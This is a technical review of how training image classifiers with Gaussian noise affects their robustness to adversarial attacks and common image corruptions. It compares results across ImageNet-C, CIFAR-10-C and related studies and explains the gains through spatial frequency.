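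Preble and colleagues attacked the input, recorded how one layer's activations changed, and computed the covariance of these changes. They then drew Gaussian noise with that covariance, so the noise was strongest in the directions in which attacks moved the activations most. They froze the network up to that layer and retrained the later layers on clean images with this noise added to the activations.

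Under a strong PGD variant with ε = 0.1, accuracy was 54% with structured noise at the second convolutional layer and 26% with unstructured noise of equal strength. At the first layer, the figures were 49% and 50%. Ordinary input noise with σ = 0.45 did about as well as structured noise against weak and moderate attacks but worse against strong ones. Combining structured noise with input noise at σ = 0.25 worked better than either method alone, particularly against strong attacks.

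Preble and colleagues also computed the covariance without attacks, from the network's responses to images with Gaussian noise. Under the same attack, accuracy was 69% at ε = 0.04, compared with 72% using the covariance from attacks, and 33% at ε = 0.18, compared with 25%. This suggests that a network's response to random noise contains much of the information about where it is vulnerable, as the half-space picture implies, and that noise added equally in every direction uses that information poorly. The size of these gains is less certain because random noise during the attack also makes the attacker's gradients noisy. Only an attack that averages over many draws of the noise can separate that effect from a real change in the decision boundary.

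## Which image corruptions noise training helps with

Training with Gaussian noise greatly improves accuracy on noisy photographs and usually helps with blur, pixelation and JPEG compression. It does almost nothing for changes in brightness, and it often makes a classifier worse on fog and low contrast. Researchers disagreed for several years about how far the benefit extends beyond noise. Most of that disagreement seems to be because they used different strengths of training noise and produced the corrupted test images in different ways.

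### Early evidence against transfer

*Understanding How Image Quality Affects Deep Neural Networks* (2016), by Samuel Dodge and Lina Karam, tested several well-known networks on degraded photographs. All of them were sensitive to blur and noise but resilient to JPEG compression and reduced contrast. Dodge and Karam suggested training on low-quality images but left that experiment to later work.

Dodge and Karam (2017), in *Quality Resilient Deep Neural Networks*, fine-tuned VGG16, a 16-layer network, with noise added to half of each batch. They drew σ uniformly between 0 and 100 on the 0 to 255 scale, or up to about 0.39 on the 0 to 1 scale. They fine-tuned another copy on blurred images, and a third on both noise and blur. The scores below are for 50 ImageNet classes and summarise accuracy over ten levels of each distortion, where 1 would mean perfect accuracy at every level.

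| Fine-tuning images | Score on noise | Score on blur |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.52 | 0.28 |
| Clean and noisy | 0.77 | 0.30 |
| Clean and blurred | 0.49 | 0.67 |
| Clean, noisy and blurred | 0.77 | 0.63 |

Noise training barely changed scores on blurred images. On three other datasets, it changed them by between −0.01 and +0.05. A single network could handle both noise and blur nearly as well as two networks that each specialised in one, but only after training on both.

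In *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks*, Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues (2018) trained ResNet-50 networks from scratch on ImageNet photographs sorted into 16 broad classes, so guessing would give 6.25% accuracy. Networks trained on one distortion recognised objects under that distortion much better than people did. But a network trained on salt-and-pepper noise, which turns random pixels black or white, did little better than guessing on uniform noise, which shifts every pixel by a random amount up to a fixed limit. The reverse was also true, although the two kinds of noise look similar to people.

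Training on more kinds of distortion didn't make networks robust to a type of noise they hadn't seen. Geirhos and colleagues trained networks on eight kinds of image, including ordinary colour photographs, but left out either uniform or salt-and-pepper noise. The networks reached 11–14% accuracy on the missing noise, compared with more than 70% for a network trained on it. The researchers concluded that augmentation with distortions alone may not be enough for robust recognition.

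### Results for each corruption

The table gives accuracy before and after noise training in three later studies, averaged over the five severities of each corruption. Ford and colleagues drew σ between 0 and 0.4 for every image. Rusak and colleagues used σ = 0.5 on half of each batch, and Kireev and colleagues did the same with σ = 0.1.

| Corruption | Ford and colleagues: ImageNet-C, Inception v3 | Rusak and colleagues: ImageNet-C, ResNet-50 | Kireev and colleagues: CIFAR-10-C, ResNet-18 |
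|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 40.3 → 67.5 | 29 → 58 | 47.1 → 90.8 |
| Shot noise | 38.7 → 67.5 | 27 → 59 | 60.1 → 91.2 |
| Impulse noise | 38.0 → 66.4 | 24 → 57 | 51.4 → 87.3 |
| Defocus blur | 40.3 → 43.4 | 39 → 47 | 83.8 → 86.5 |
| Glass blur | 26.4 → 39.4 | 27 → 38 | 56.6 → 79.3 |
| Motion blur | not run | 39 → 43 | 79.1 → 82.2 |
| Zoom blur | 31.6 → 33.0 | 36 → 42 | 79.7 → 85.2 |
| Snow | not run | 33 → 35 | 82.8 → 85.9 |
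| Frost | not run | 38 → 44 | 80.6 → 87.2 |
| Fog | 60.0 → 54.0 | 46 → 44 | 88.5 → 78.7 |
| Brightness | 68.6 → 68.8 | 68 → 68 | 93.3 → 91.2 |
| Contrast | 45.2 → 39.0 | 39 → 39 | 76.4 → 66.3 |
| Elastic distortion | 46.8 → 51.6 | 45 → 50 | 84.4 → 86.3 |
| Pixelation | 42.8 → 51.8 | 45 → 55 | 76.7 → 87.7 |
| JPEG compression | 56.2 → 63.6 | 53 → 62 | 79.3 → 89.8 |
| Average | 45.0 → 52.6 | 39.2 → 49.4 | 74.6 → 85.0 |

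Ford and colleagues' average covers only eleven corruptions. They left out Gaussian noise because the network had trained on it, and motion blur, snow and frost because of software problems.

All three studies show the same general pattern. The largest gains are on the three kinds of noise, including shot noise, which imitates the random arrival of light at a camera sensor, and impulse noise, a coloured form of salt-and-pepper noise. The next largest are on glass blur, pixelation and JPEG compression, which all damage fine detail. Gains on the other blurs are smaller. Performance gets worse on fog in every column and on contrast in two.

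Noise training lowers accuracy on foggy and low-contrast images, and the loss grows with severity. In Ford and colleagues' CIFAR-10 experiments, a standard network scored 85.7% at the strongest contrast reduction and 76.6% in the thickest fog, while a network trained on noise with σ up to 0.1 scored 19.4% and 38.0%. This is probably because fog and contrast loss mostly change the coarse structure of an image, which noise training teaches a network to rely on.

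The results differ on MNIST-C, which applies 15 corruptions to MNIST's handwritten digits. Rusak and colleagues' noise training raised average accuracy there from 86.9% to 92.4% and accuracy on fog from 50% to 91%. It did not help with shifted digits, where accuracy went from 57% to 56%.

### Why the studies disagreed

Rusak and colleagues attribute the failure in Geirhos and colleagues' experiments to much stronger noise, and the published settings support this. Geirhos and colleagues converted each image to greyscale and cut its contrast to 30% before adding uniform noise with a range of up to ±0.9. At that range, the noise has a standard deviation of 0.52, which is equivalent, relative to the image's contrast, to σ = 1.7 on a full-contrast image before clipping. By this measure, four of Geirhos and colleagues' eight noise levels were at least as strong as the strongest Gaussian noise in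 ImageNet-C, where σ = 0.38.

With very strong noise, the methods that do best may also be specific to one kind of noise. Salt-and-pepper noise leaves the remaining pixels untouched, so a network can do well by ignoring black and white pixels and relying on the others. Uniform noise disturbs every pixel, so the network has to average neighbouring pixels instead. At milder levels, moderate averaging may be enough for both. Rusak and colleagues' results fit this explanation, since training on Gaussian noise raised accuracy on impulse noise from 24% to 57%. No experiment here varied severity alone, so the explanation remains unproven.

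It doesn't cover Dodge and Karam, whose noise was no stronger than ImageNet-C's and who kept half of each batch clean. Their noise, with an average σ of about 0.2, may have been too weak to help with blur. When Rusak and colleagues drew σ from five levels that also averaged about 0.2, accuracy on the four blurs rose by about 3 points on average, compared with about 7 at σ = 0.5. Dodge and Karam's average gain on blur over four datasets was about 2 points, close to the smaller of these two increases. Their blur was also heavy, with a width of up to 10 pixels.

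The results of Ford and colleagues and Rusak and colleagues differ less than their totals suggest. Rusak's group repeated the experiment with Inception v3 and σ = 0.4, and compared the model's accuracy on the published ImageNet-C files with the accuracy Ford's group had reported for the same files. The table averages the results for the individual corruptions.

| Inception v3, published files | Three noise corruptions | Twelve other corruptions |
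|---|---|---|
| Ford and colleagues, standard training | 35.2% | 39.4% |
| Ford and colleagues, noise training | 38.9% | 43.4% |
| Rusak and colleagues, standard training | 40.3% | 42.0% |
| Rusak and colleagues, noise training | 59.9% | 46.9% |

On corruptions other than noise, noise training gained 4.0 points in one study and 4.9 in the other. Almost all of the difference between the studies is on the noise corruptions, where the gains were 3.7 and 19.7 points. This difference can't be due to architecture, because both teams used Inception v3.

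### Corruptions in memory and on file

JPEG compression accounts for much of the difference. ImageNet-C comes as JPEG images, but researchers can also run its code and feed each corrupted image straight to the network. Ford and colleagues did both, and accuracy on the strongest Gaussian noise dropped from 57% on the uncompressed images to 10% on the JPEGs. In one case, their noise-trained network correctly classified a noisy image of a space shuttle with 99% confidence but classified the compressed version as a submarine.

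Over all five severities, noise training raised accuracy on Gaussian noise by 27 points when the noise was added in memory (40.3% to 67.5%), but by only 4 points on the JPEG-compressed files (36.6% to 40.3%). JPEG compression rounds off the finest detail in small blocks of pixels, so the noise in one pixel is no longer independent of the noise in its neighbours, as it was in training.

Compression also hides the harm that noise training does on fog and contrast. With the corruptions applied in memory, noise training lowered accuracy by 6 points on each. On the compressed files, accuracy was almost the same without and with noise training, at 52.4% and 52.3% on fog and 35.9% and 35.8% on contrast. The noise-trained network handles JPEG artefacts better, so it lost much less accuracy from compression, which cancelled the standard network's advantage.

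Rusak and colleagues used the published files, as the benchmark's creators advise, and their networks kept most of their gain on noise. They also added training noise in memory, so their networks were not trained on compressed noise. Stronger average noise, clean images in each batch and pretrained weights could each explain why the gain persisted, but neither study separates their effects. Results from the two versions of ImageNet-C are not comparable. CIFAR-10-C avoids the problem because its files store the images without compression.

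### Adversarial noise training

Rusak and colleagues also tried to find the type of noise that harms a classifier most and train on it, a method they call adversarial noise training. In ordinary adversarial training, the adversary chooses a change for each pixel of a particular image. Here the adversary chooses only a probability distribution, and the noise for every pixel is drawn from it independently of the image.

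The adversary is a small neural network called the noise generator, with 983 adjustable parameters. It receives Gaussian noise and turns it into noise with a different distribution. All its filters are one pixel wide, so the output at each pixel depends only on the input at that pixel, and the noise can't form patterns across the image. The algorithm then rescales the noise so that its ℓ2 length after clipping is a fixed number ε. Writing φ for the generator's parameters and p_φ for its distribution, the objective is

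minimise over θ, maximise over φ: E{(x, y) ~ D} E{δ ~ p_φ} [ L(θ, clip(x + δ), y) ], with ‖δ‖₂ = ε

The researchers set ε to 135, the average length of clipped Gaussian noise with σ = 0.5. Training goes as follows.

1. Start with a classifier pretrained on clean images and a generator that outputs Gaussian noise.
2. Update the generator so that its noise raises the classifier's loss.
3. Build a batch in which 50% of the images are clean, 30% have noise from the current generator and 20% have noise from earlier versions of it.
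4. Update the classifier to lower its loss on this batch.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4. About three times per pass over the training set, replace the generator with a new one trained from scratch against the current classifier.

The earlier versions in step 3 keep the classifier from forgetting noise it has already learned to handle. Without them, accuracy on ImageNet-C was 48.9% instead of 51.1%. Replacing the generator in step 5 keeps it from continuing to produce a noise distribution that no longer harms the classifier.

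To measure robustness to noise, Rusak and colleagues drew noise in a random direction and increased its length until the classifier made an error. The table gives the median length over the test images.

| Training | Gaussian noise | Most harmful noise found |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 39.0 | 15.7 |
| Gaussian noise, σ = 0.5 | 74.8 | 31.8 |
| Adversarial noise | 136.7 | 95.4 |

Ignoring clipping, the lengths for Gaussian noise correspond to σ of about 0.10, 0.19 and 0.35. Uniform noise gave almost the same results as Gaussian noise for all three networks, so robustness to one carried over to the other.

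On ImageNet-C, the extra benefit was much smaller. The next table gives accuracy for the ResNet-50. Stylised training mixes ordinary photographs with copies repainted in the styles of random artworks, which preserves shapes but changes textures.

| Training | Clean images | All 15 corruptions | Twelve that are not noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 76.1% | 39.2% | 42.3% |
| Stylised | 74.6% | 45.2% | 46.6% |
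| AugMix | 77.5% | 48.3% | 50.4% |
| Gaussian noise, σ = 0.5 | 75.9% | 49.4% | 47.1% |
| Adversarial noise | 76.0% | 51.1% | 47.7% |
| Adversarial noise, 3 × 3 patterns | 76.1% | 50.4% | 47.0% |
| Adversarial noise, 3 × 3 patterns, and stylised | 74.1% | 52.6% | 50.6% |

Adversarial noise beat tuned Gaussian noise by 1.7 points overall, but by only 0.6 points when the noise corruptions are excluded. On MNIST-C, both methods scored 92.4%. Training on noise drawn at random from the learned distributions also gave 51.1% on ImageNet-C, and 47.3% without the noise corruptions. This suggests that the variety of the noise matters more than training the two networks against each other.

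In the 3 × 3 version, the noise in neighbouring pixels can be correlated, which produces small blobs. It raised accuracy on snow from 36% to 39% but did no better overall. Kireev and colleagues later tested it on ImageNet-100, where it scored 57.7% on corrupted images, compared with 55.2% for training with Gaussian noise on half of each batch. They fine-tuned the adversarial-noise network and trained the Gaussian one from scratch, so the comparison probably favours adversarial noise.

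Adding stylised images to noise training improves its weak results on fog and contrast. A ResNet-50 trained with both Gaussian noise and stylised images scored 57% on fog and 53% on contrast, compared with 44% and 39% with noise alone.

### AugMix and small adversarial changes

AugMix, which trains on blends of transformed copies of an image, does better than Gaussian noise training on clean images and on most corruptions other than noise, as the table above shows. Its largest advantages are on contrast (51% against 39%), motion blur (54% against 43%) and zoom blur (49% against 42%). Noise training does better on the noise corruptions, by 17 to 19 points, and slightly better on glass blur and JPEG compression.

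On smaller datasets, AugMix's lead depends partly on an extra loss term that encourages consistent predictions. When Kireev and colleagues ran AugMix without this term, its accuracy on ImageNet-100-C fell from 59.3% to 52.3%, below the 55.2% from noise training. On CIFAR-10-C, both versions of AugMix beat noise training, with accuracies of 86.6% and 88.6% against 85.0%.

Noise training also makes a classifier's confidence more reliable on corrupted images, though AugMix does this better. Calibration error is the average gap between a classifier's confidence and its accuracy. On ImageNet-100-C, it was 10.0% for standard training, 6.1% with noise added to half of each batch, and 1.9% for AugMix with the consistency term.

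Adversarial training had a reputation for performing poorly against common corruptions. Rusak and colleagues found that an adversarially trained ResNet-50 scored 29.1% on ImageNet-C, ten points below a standard one. On fog, it scored 5.8%, compared with 45.8% for the standard network. Kireev and colleagues argue that the image changes used to train such networks were too large. On CIFAR-10-C, their standard network scored about 74.5%. Adversarial training with the usual ℓ∞ limit of 8/255 gave 73.8%, but a limit of 1/255 gave 82.7%, and an ℓ2 limit of 0.1 gave 83.4%.

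The Gaussian noise in CIFAR-10-C has an average ℓ2 length of 2.2 to 5.3, more than twenty times that limit, yet the training still improved accuracy on it. By the half-space formula, moving the boundary slightly farther from an image also reduces errors on much longer random noise.

Kireev and colleagues say that adversarial training with a small ℓ2 radius almost matches noise training without any knowledge of the test corruptions. Their accuracy figures for the twelve corruptions that are not noise average about the same for both methods, at 83.8% for adversarial training and 83.9% for noise on half of each batch. On ImageNet-100-C, adversarial training raised accuracy from 47.5% to only 48.4%, while noise on half of each batch raised it to 55.2%. Adversarial training also needs an additional gradient computation at every training step.

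Kireev and colleagues developed a variant of adversarial training that adds small adversarial changes to the activations of several layers as well as to the input. Combined with AugMix and its consistency term, it reached 89.6% accuracy on CIFAR-10-C and 61.1% on ImageNet-100-C, their best results on both.

### Noise in the test set

Three of the 15 corruptions in this benchmark are kinds of noise, so a noise-trained network has an advantage on more than the one that exactly matches its training noise. Kireev and colleagues point out that removing only Gaussian noise from the test is not enough, because training with it also affects the other kinds. In the table of individual corruptions, performance on shot and impulse noise improves about as much as performance on Gaussian noise.

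Rusak and colleagues tried to avoid the overlap between training and test noise by training on speckle noise, which is stronger in brighter pixels and belongs to a separate group of corruptions set aside for tuning. That network scored 46.4% on ImageNet-C, ahead of almost every earlier method. But its accuracy rose from 29% to 55% on Gaussian noise and from 27% to 58% on shot noise, while on the twelve corruptions that are not noise it averaged about 44.6%, only 2.3 points above standard training. Their 3 × 3 adversarial noise, which they counted as different from the test noise, may also overlap with it, since the network trained on it scored 64–65% on all three noise corruptions.

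Leaving out all the noise corruptions gives a fairer test of noise training. In Rusak and colleagues' ResNet-50 results, the three noise corruptions account for about six of the ten points gained. The average gain on the other twelve was 4.8 points, which is real but not exceptional. A standard ResNet-152, with three times as many layers and no noise training, scored 47.9% on these twelve, against 47.1% for the noise-trained ResNet-50.

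Their choice of σ = 0.5 also relied on ImageNet-C scores, but this probably matters little. When Kireev and colleagues chose the radius for adversarial training on four separate validation corruptions, nearly every setting stayed the same.

Noise training doesn't help with changes other than image corruption. Kireev and colleagues found no gain from adding noise to half of each training batch when they tested on ImageNet-100 versions of two harder test sets. On ImageNet-A, a set of natural photographs chosen because classifiers get them wrong, accuracy was 5.7% with noise and 5.9% with standard training. On ImageNet-R, which contains drawings, sculptures and other renditions of objects, it was 32.6% with noise and 33.2% with standard training.

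### Large pretrained models

Researchers still use ImageNet-C in 2026, often to test methods that adapt a pretrained network while it is in use. *WISE-ATTA* (2026) does this with a ResNet-50 and a vision transformer, and reports only the strongest severity, as is common in that field. Results at that severity alone are not comparable with the five-severity averages above.

Noise remains a weakness of models trained on far more data than ImageNet. CLIP, which OpenAI trained on images paired with captions, scored 25.7% on average over the 15 corruptions in *Prototype-Based Test-Time Adaptation of Vision-Language Models* (2026). It scored 55.0% on brightness but only 13.0% on Gaussian noise, 14.4% on shot noise and 13.7% on impulse noise. The paper's adaptation method raised the average to 26.3% but did not improve the Gaussian noise score, which was 12.9%. In *SwordBench* (2026), CLIP's accuracy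 fell visibly from the third severity level of Gaussian noise and the fourth of shot noise, the only two corruptions that caused consistent drops across different versions of the image network.

In *Robustness of Vision Foundation Models to Common Perturbations*, Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested six large models from OpenAI and Meta on nine kinds of everyday image change, such as JPEG compression and adjustments to brightness and contrast. They found that the models were generally not robust and that the changes also lowered accuracy on tasks that used the models' outputs. They propose fine-tuning as a remedy, the method Rusak and colleagues used to apply noise.

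*Distilling Vision Transformers for Distortion-Robust Representation Learning* (2026) cites evidence that fine-tuning a model pretrained on a large dataset makes it more robust than training from scratch. It also repeats the 2018 conclusion that training on particular corruptions fails to generalise. The results for moderate Gaussian noise contradict that conclusion. *Edge Reliability Gap in Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes an evaluation of 84 CLIP models in which fine-tuning could weaken their useful tendency to recognise objects by shape. The models' sensitivity to blur depended strongly on the architecture of the image network.

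These papers show that large models still need better robustness to noise, but not that Gaussian noise training provides it. The detailed evidence for the method comes from networks trained only on ImageNet, such as ResNet-50 and Inception v3. Fine-tuning CLIP with noise would probably raise its accuracy on noisy images, since accuracy on noise corruptions improved in every study above. It is much less certain whether fine-tuning would also help with blur and compression, or how much it would reduce accuracy on clean images and on tasks outside the fine-tuning data.

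## Why the gains depend on spatial frequency

Noise training raises accuracy on noise, blur and JPEG compression but often lowers it on fog and low contrast. Yin and colleagues proposed that the effect depends on whether a corruption mostly changes an image's fine detail or its broad areas of light and dark. Later experiments support this for corruptions that change fine detail, but much less clearly for those that change broad areas.

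### Images as sums of waves

Spatial frequency measures how often brightness rises and falls across an image. A sky that darkens gradually towards the top varies at a low frequency, while fur, grass and film grain vary at high frequencies. The Fourier transform expresses an image as a sum of striped wave patterns, each with its own frequency, direction, strength and position (phase). In one colour channel of a CIFAR-10 image, the frequencies range from zero (the average brightness) to 16 cycles across the image. The energy of a wave is the square of its strength.

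In photographs, most of the energy is at low frequencies. *Certified Adversarial Defenses Meet Out-of-Distribution Corruptions* (Sun, Mehra and colleagues, 2021) describes the spectrum of natural images as a power law with an exponent of about 2. By that rule, a wave with 16 cycles across the picture has about 1/256 of the energy of a wave with one cycle.

Gaussian noise spreads its energy evenly across spatial frequencies. Each wave, suitably scaled, is a fixed direction in the space of images, and the noise has standard deviation σ in every direction. The nine lowest of the 1024 frequencies receive less than 1% of the noise energy but hold much of the energy of a photograph. The noise is therefore much stronger, relative to the image, at high frequencies than at low ones.

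Training with Gaussian noise shrinks a linear model's weights, especially those on low-variance inputs. Under squared error, if the inputs are uncorrelated, noise of variance σ² multiplies the best weight on an input of variance S by S/(S + σ²). The strengths of different spatial frequencies in photographs are roughly uncorrelated, so about the same factor applies to each frequency. A frequency with S = 100σ² keeps 99% of its weight, and one with S = σ²/10 keeps 9%. Low frequencies have the most variance in photographs, so noise training makes a linear model rely more on them.

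Deep networks use high-frequency information, so losing it can reduce their accuracy. Yin and colleagues trained and tested ImageNet networks on heavily filtered images. Accuracy was still above 30% when only low frequencies were left and the pictures looked like blobs of colour. With only high frequencies left, it was above 50%, even though people could see almost nothing in the images.

### Fourier heat maps

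A Fourier heat map shows how sensitive a network is to each frequency. Yin and colleagues made theirs as follows.

1. Choose a frequency and direction, and construct the matching wave with an ℓ2 length of 1.
2. Multiply the wave by a fixed length (4 for CIFAR-10, 15.7 for ImageNet) and by +1 or −1 at random, separately for each colour channel.
3. Add it to the test images and measure the network's error rate.
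4. Repeat for every wave, and plot the error rates on a grid with the lowest frequencies at the centre.

Three copies of a Wide ResNet-28-10 were compared on CIFAR-10, one each with standard, noise and adversarial training. The standard network made many errors at all but the lowest frequencies. Noise and adversarial training both greatly reduced errors at high frequencies but slightly increased them at the very lowest.

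The ImageNet maps for a ResNet-50 showed the same change after noise training. AutoAugment gave the largest area of low error around the centre. Some waves in this test cut accuracy below 30%, and waves of length 24 could cut it below 10%, although people could still easily recognise the pictures.

Researchers still use these maps. *Sparsity-Adaptive Sharpness-Aware Minimization* (2026) uses them to compare compressed networks on CIFAR-10, but leaves for future work a systematic check of how they relate to corruption accuracy on larger images. *Contrast Sensitivity in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2025) applies a similar test to models that answer questions about pictures. At equal energy, noise did the most damage in the frequency bands where these models were most sensitive.

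### Filtered noise and filtered images

Yin and colleagues then drew Gaussian noise for each CIFAR-10 test image, removed all frequencies outside a chosen band, rescaled the rest to an ℓ2 norm of 8, and added it to the image. The standard network had less than half the error rate of the noise-trained and adversarially trained networks when the noise contained only the 3 × 3 block of lowest frequencies, but it did far worse than both on high-frequency noise.

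They also trained networks with a fixed filter on the input, which biases the networks toward some frequencies without adding noise. The low-pass filter kept the 15 × 15 block of lowest frequencies, and the high-pass filter kept the 31 × 31 block of highest ones. The table gives accuracy on some of the CIFAR-10-C corruptions.

| Test images | Standard | Noise training | Low-pass filter | High-pass filter |
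|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 96.3% | 93.7% | 92.4% | 93.8% |
| Contrast loss | 82.3% | 57.0% | 69.2% | 78.1% |
| Fog | 90.0% | 71.9% | 81.9% | 88.1% |
| Gaussian blur | 72.7% | 79.1% | 89.3% | 64.5% |
| Pixelation | 73.2% | 89.8% | 91.6% | 62.3% |
| Shot noise | 67.7% | 92.3% | 74.5% | 53.7% |

The low-pass filter changed accuracy in the same direction as noise training in every row, which is good evidence that a preference for low frequencies causes part of the pattern. But it raised accuracy on shot noise by only 7 points, compared with 25 for noise training. The filter lets through 22% of the energy of Gaussian noise, and a network that has never trained on noise has not learned to classify images containing the noise that remains.

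On ImageNet, a high-pass filter had the opposite effect, as the frequency account predicts. It raised accuracy on fog from 57.2% to 64.6% and on contrast loss from 44.5% to 49.1%, and lowered accuracy on Gaussian noise from 44.9% to 39.8%.

### The share of high-frequency energy

To compare all the corruptions at once, Yin and colleagues calculated how much of the change that each one makes to an image lies at high frequencies. If C(x) is the corrupted version of image x, and H is a filter that keeps only high frequencies, the share is

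‖H(C(x) − x)‖² / ‖C(x) − x‖²

For CIFAR-10, the high-pass filter H kept the 27 × 27 block of highest frequencies, which is 71% of all frequencies, so it keeps about 71% of the energy of unclipped Gaussian noise. It keeps only a small share of the energy of fog and contrast loss.

"A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision" plots each corruption's share of high-frequency energy against the change in accuracy relative to the standard network, with a fitted line for each kind of training. The line rises for noise training, adversarial training and the low-pass filter, because these networks gained accuracy on corruptions with a high share and lost it on those with a low share. The high-pass network lost most on corruptions with a high share. AutoAugment improved accuracy on nearly every corruption and had the best average, 86.1% against 82.9% for noise training.

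The plot is weaker evidence than the filter experiments because it has only about 15 corruptions, and several of those with a high share are kinds of noise. A noise-trained network would do well on these whatever the role of frequency.

### The fog-noise experiment

If frequency alone decided which gains carry over, training on low-frequency noise should help with fog. Yin and colleagues tested this with "fog noise". They measured how strongly the fog corruption typically changes each wave, then gave each wave an independent random strength of the same typical size, so fog noise has the same energy as fog at every frequency. The table gives accuracy on CIFAR-10 images with the benchmark's fog corruption.

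| Fog severity | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 96.1% | 94.8% | 94.0% | 90.7% | 74.3% |
| Training on fog noise | 90.9% | 87.3% | 81.2% | 71.8% | 46.3% |

Training on fog noise made the network less sensitive to low-frequency waves on the heat map, as intended, but lowered its accuracy on fog at every severity. At the strongest severity, accuracy fell from 74% to 46%.

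Yin and colleagues suggest that the gains depend on frequency because low frequencies carry most of the information in photographs, so a network can learn to ignore high-frequency noise much more easily than low-frequency noise. In their filtering experiments, accuracy fell far faster when they removed low frequencies than when they removed high ones.

Another likely reason is that the energy at each frequency does not fully describe a corruption. Contrast loss, for example, subtracts a faded copy of the image from the original, so the change has the same pattern as the image. Random noise with the same spectrum is unrelated to the image and can cover up the object. A network can learn to handle one but not the other.

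Saikia, Schmid and Brox (2021), in *Improving robustness against common corruptions with frequency biased models*, found that a different low-frequency augmentation does transfer. They fine-tuned a ResNet-18, already trained with AugMix on ImageNet-100, on images with altered contrast. Its errors on fog, frost and brightness fell, its clean error stayed at 11.8%, and its average error over the 15 corruptions fell from 40.9% to 39.1%. That average overstates the transfer because it includes contrast loss, but fog, frost and brightness were new to the network.

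### Similarity between augmentation and corruption

Mintun, Kirillov and Xie (2021), in *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness*, tested the broader explanation that an augmentation helps with corruptions that look like it. To measure similarity, they took a network trained on ordinary images and recorded the average shift each transformation caused in the outputs of its last hidden layer over 100 images. They defined the distance between an augmentation method and a corruption as the distance from the corruption's average shift to that of the closest of 100,000 random samples of the augmentation.

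The closest sample matters more than the average because a few relevant examples are enough for robustness. When Mintun and colleagues trained classifiers on a mixture of impulse noise and motion blur, errors on impulse noise stayed low until its share of the mixture was almost zero. This agrees with the finding that adding noise to 5–10% of training images gives most of the robustness to that noise.

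One study trained a network on CIFAR-10 with each of 512 combinations of nine image transformations. For 12 of the 15 corruptions in CIFAR-10-C, the rank correlation between error and the distance from augmentation to corruption was above 0.6. The distance worked poorly for brightness and did not predict how well AutoAugment does on fog. Patch Gaussian, which adds noise inside a random square, was close to the noise corruptions and also to glass blur, which looks grainy because it shuffles neighbouring pixels.

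If the gains come from the augmentation's similarity to the test corruptions, they should shrink on corruptions it doesn't resemble. Mintun and colleagues built ImageNet-C-bar from ten corruptions that their measure placed far from those in ImageNet-C but that were about as hard for a standard network. Patch Gaussian lowered the error of a ResNet-50 by 8.8 points on ImageNet-C (from 58.1% to 49.3%), but by only 1.1 points on the new set (from 57.7% to 56.6%).

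Results on two of the new CIFAR-10 noise corruptions also differ by frequency. Patch Gaussian cut the error on scattered dark pixels, which are high-frequency, from 42.9% to 9.0%. It raised the error on brownish noise, which varies slowly across the image, from 27.2% to 30.1%. Training with Gaussian noise therefore does not prepare a network for every kind of noise. Similarity to the training noise and spatial frequency both predict this result.

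### Low-frequency preference without noise training

Some methods push a network towards low frequencies without making it robust to noise. *Promoting Shape Bias in CNNs* (2025) trains a network to respond similarly to an image and a blurred copy of it. This helped with pixelation but lowered accuracy on the noise corruptions by 1.91 points, and the average gain over all corruptions was only 0.27 points. *Frequency Regularization* (2025) found that a penalty on the squared weights made a network rely more on low frequencies. The network performed better on low-resolution images, but its accuracy fell faster than the baseline's as Gaussian noise increased.

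These results are consistent with the low-pass filter's small gain on noise. Gaussian noise also disturbs low frequencies, so a network that depends on them still has to learn to handle the noise.

Gavrikov and Keuper (2024), in *Can Biases in ImageNet Models Explain Generalization?*, compared 48 ResNet-50 networks that were trained in different ways. They measured each network's low-frequency bias by how much accuracy it kept when only the lowest frequencies of the images were left. Networks with a stronger bias tended to resist adversarial attacks better, but the bias had no meaningful correlation with accuracy on corrupted images.

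Networks with a modest ability to use high frequencies tended to perform better on both clean and corrupted images. Even the network that used high frequencies best recognised only 9% of images from them alone. The study is correlational, but it gives little reason to make a low-frequency bias a goal in itself.

### Covering more of the spectrum

If each augmentation protects some frequencies and exposes others, combining them should help. Saikia and colleagues trained one network for high frequencies, using Gaussian noise and blur, and another for low frequencies, using contrast changes, and averaged their predictions. On ImageNet-100 the pair had a clean error of 11.4% and a corruption error of 28.4%. Two networks each trained on all three augmentations had errors of 11.0% and 29.0%, respectively, so specialising by frequency gained little. Training the high-frequency network with an added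 penalty that smooths its first layer's output lowered the pair's corruption error to 25.9% and raised its clean error to 11.7%.

Other methods choose training noise by its frequency. *Fourier-Based Augmentations for Improved Robustness and Uncertainty Calibration* (2022) adds such noise to AugMix. Vaish, Wang and Strisciuglio (2024), in *Fourier-basis functions to bridge augmentation gap*, add a single wave of random frequency, direction and strength to each colour channel. These images get separate batch normalisation and a separate loss term. With a ResNet-18, this raised CIFAR-10-C accuracy from 73.7% to 88.2% and clean accuracy from 94.2% to 94.7%. Kireev and colleagues reached 85.0% on CIFAR-10-C and 93.2% on clean images with Gaussian noise on half of each batch, though with a different training recipe.

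When Vaish and colleagues passed the wave-covered images through the ordinary normalisation, accuracy was 83.3% on corrupted images and 92.4% on clean ones. This is some evidence that batch normalisation contributes to σ-overfitting, although the two versions also used different losses.

Sun and colleagues found that noise-trained classifiers used with randomised smoothing are less robust to low-frequency corruptions. They measured the average certified radius, the distance within which the smoothed classifier's answer provably cannot change. On CIFAR-10 it was 0.461 for clean images, 0.435 for high-frequency corruptions and 0.301 for low-frequency ones. Their augmentation, FourierMix, changes the strength of every wave in an image by a similar proportion and shifts its phase. When both methods used the same consistency term in the loss, adding FourierMix to Gaussian noise raised the average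 radius for low-frequency corruptions from 0.346 to 0.375 but lowered it for high-frequency ones from 0.520 to 0.504.

Noise augmentation does not always lower accuracy on fog and reduced contrast. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *FastDINOv2*, trained a vision transformer on ImageNet-100 images without labels, then fitted a simple classifier to its outputs. Adding noise to a random square of each training image raised accuracy on Gaussian noise from 21.7% to 48.7%, on fog and reduced contrast by about 2 points each, and on clean images from 73.5% to 74.1%. The clean area around the square may preserve information that noise on the whole image destroys, but the experiment did not include whole-image noise for comparison.

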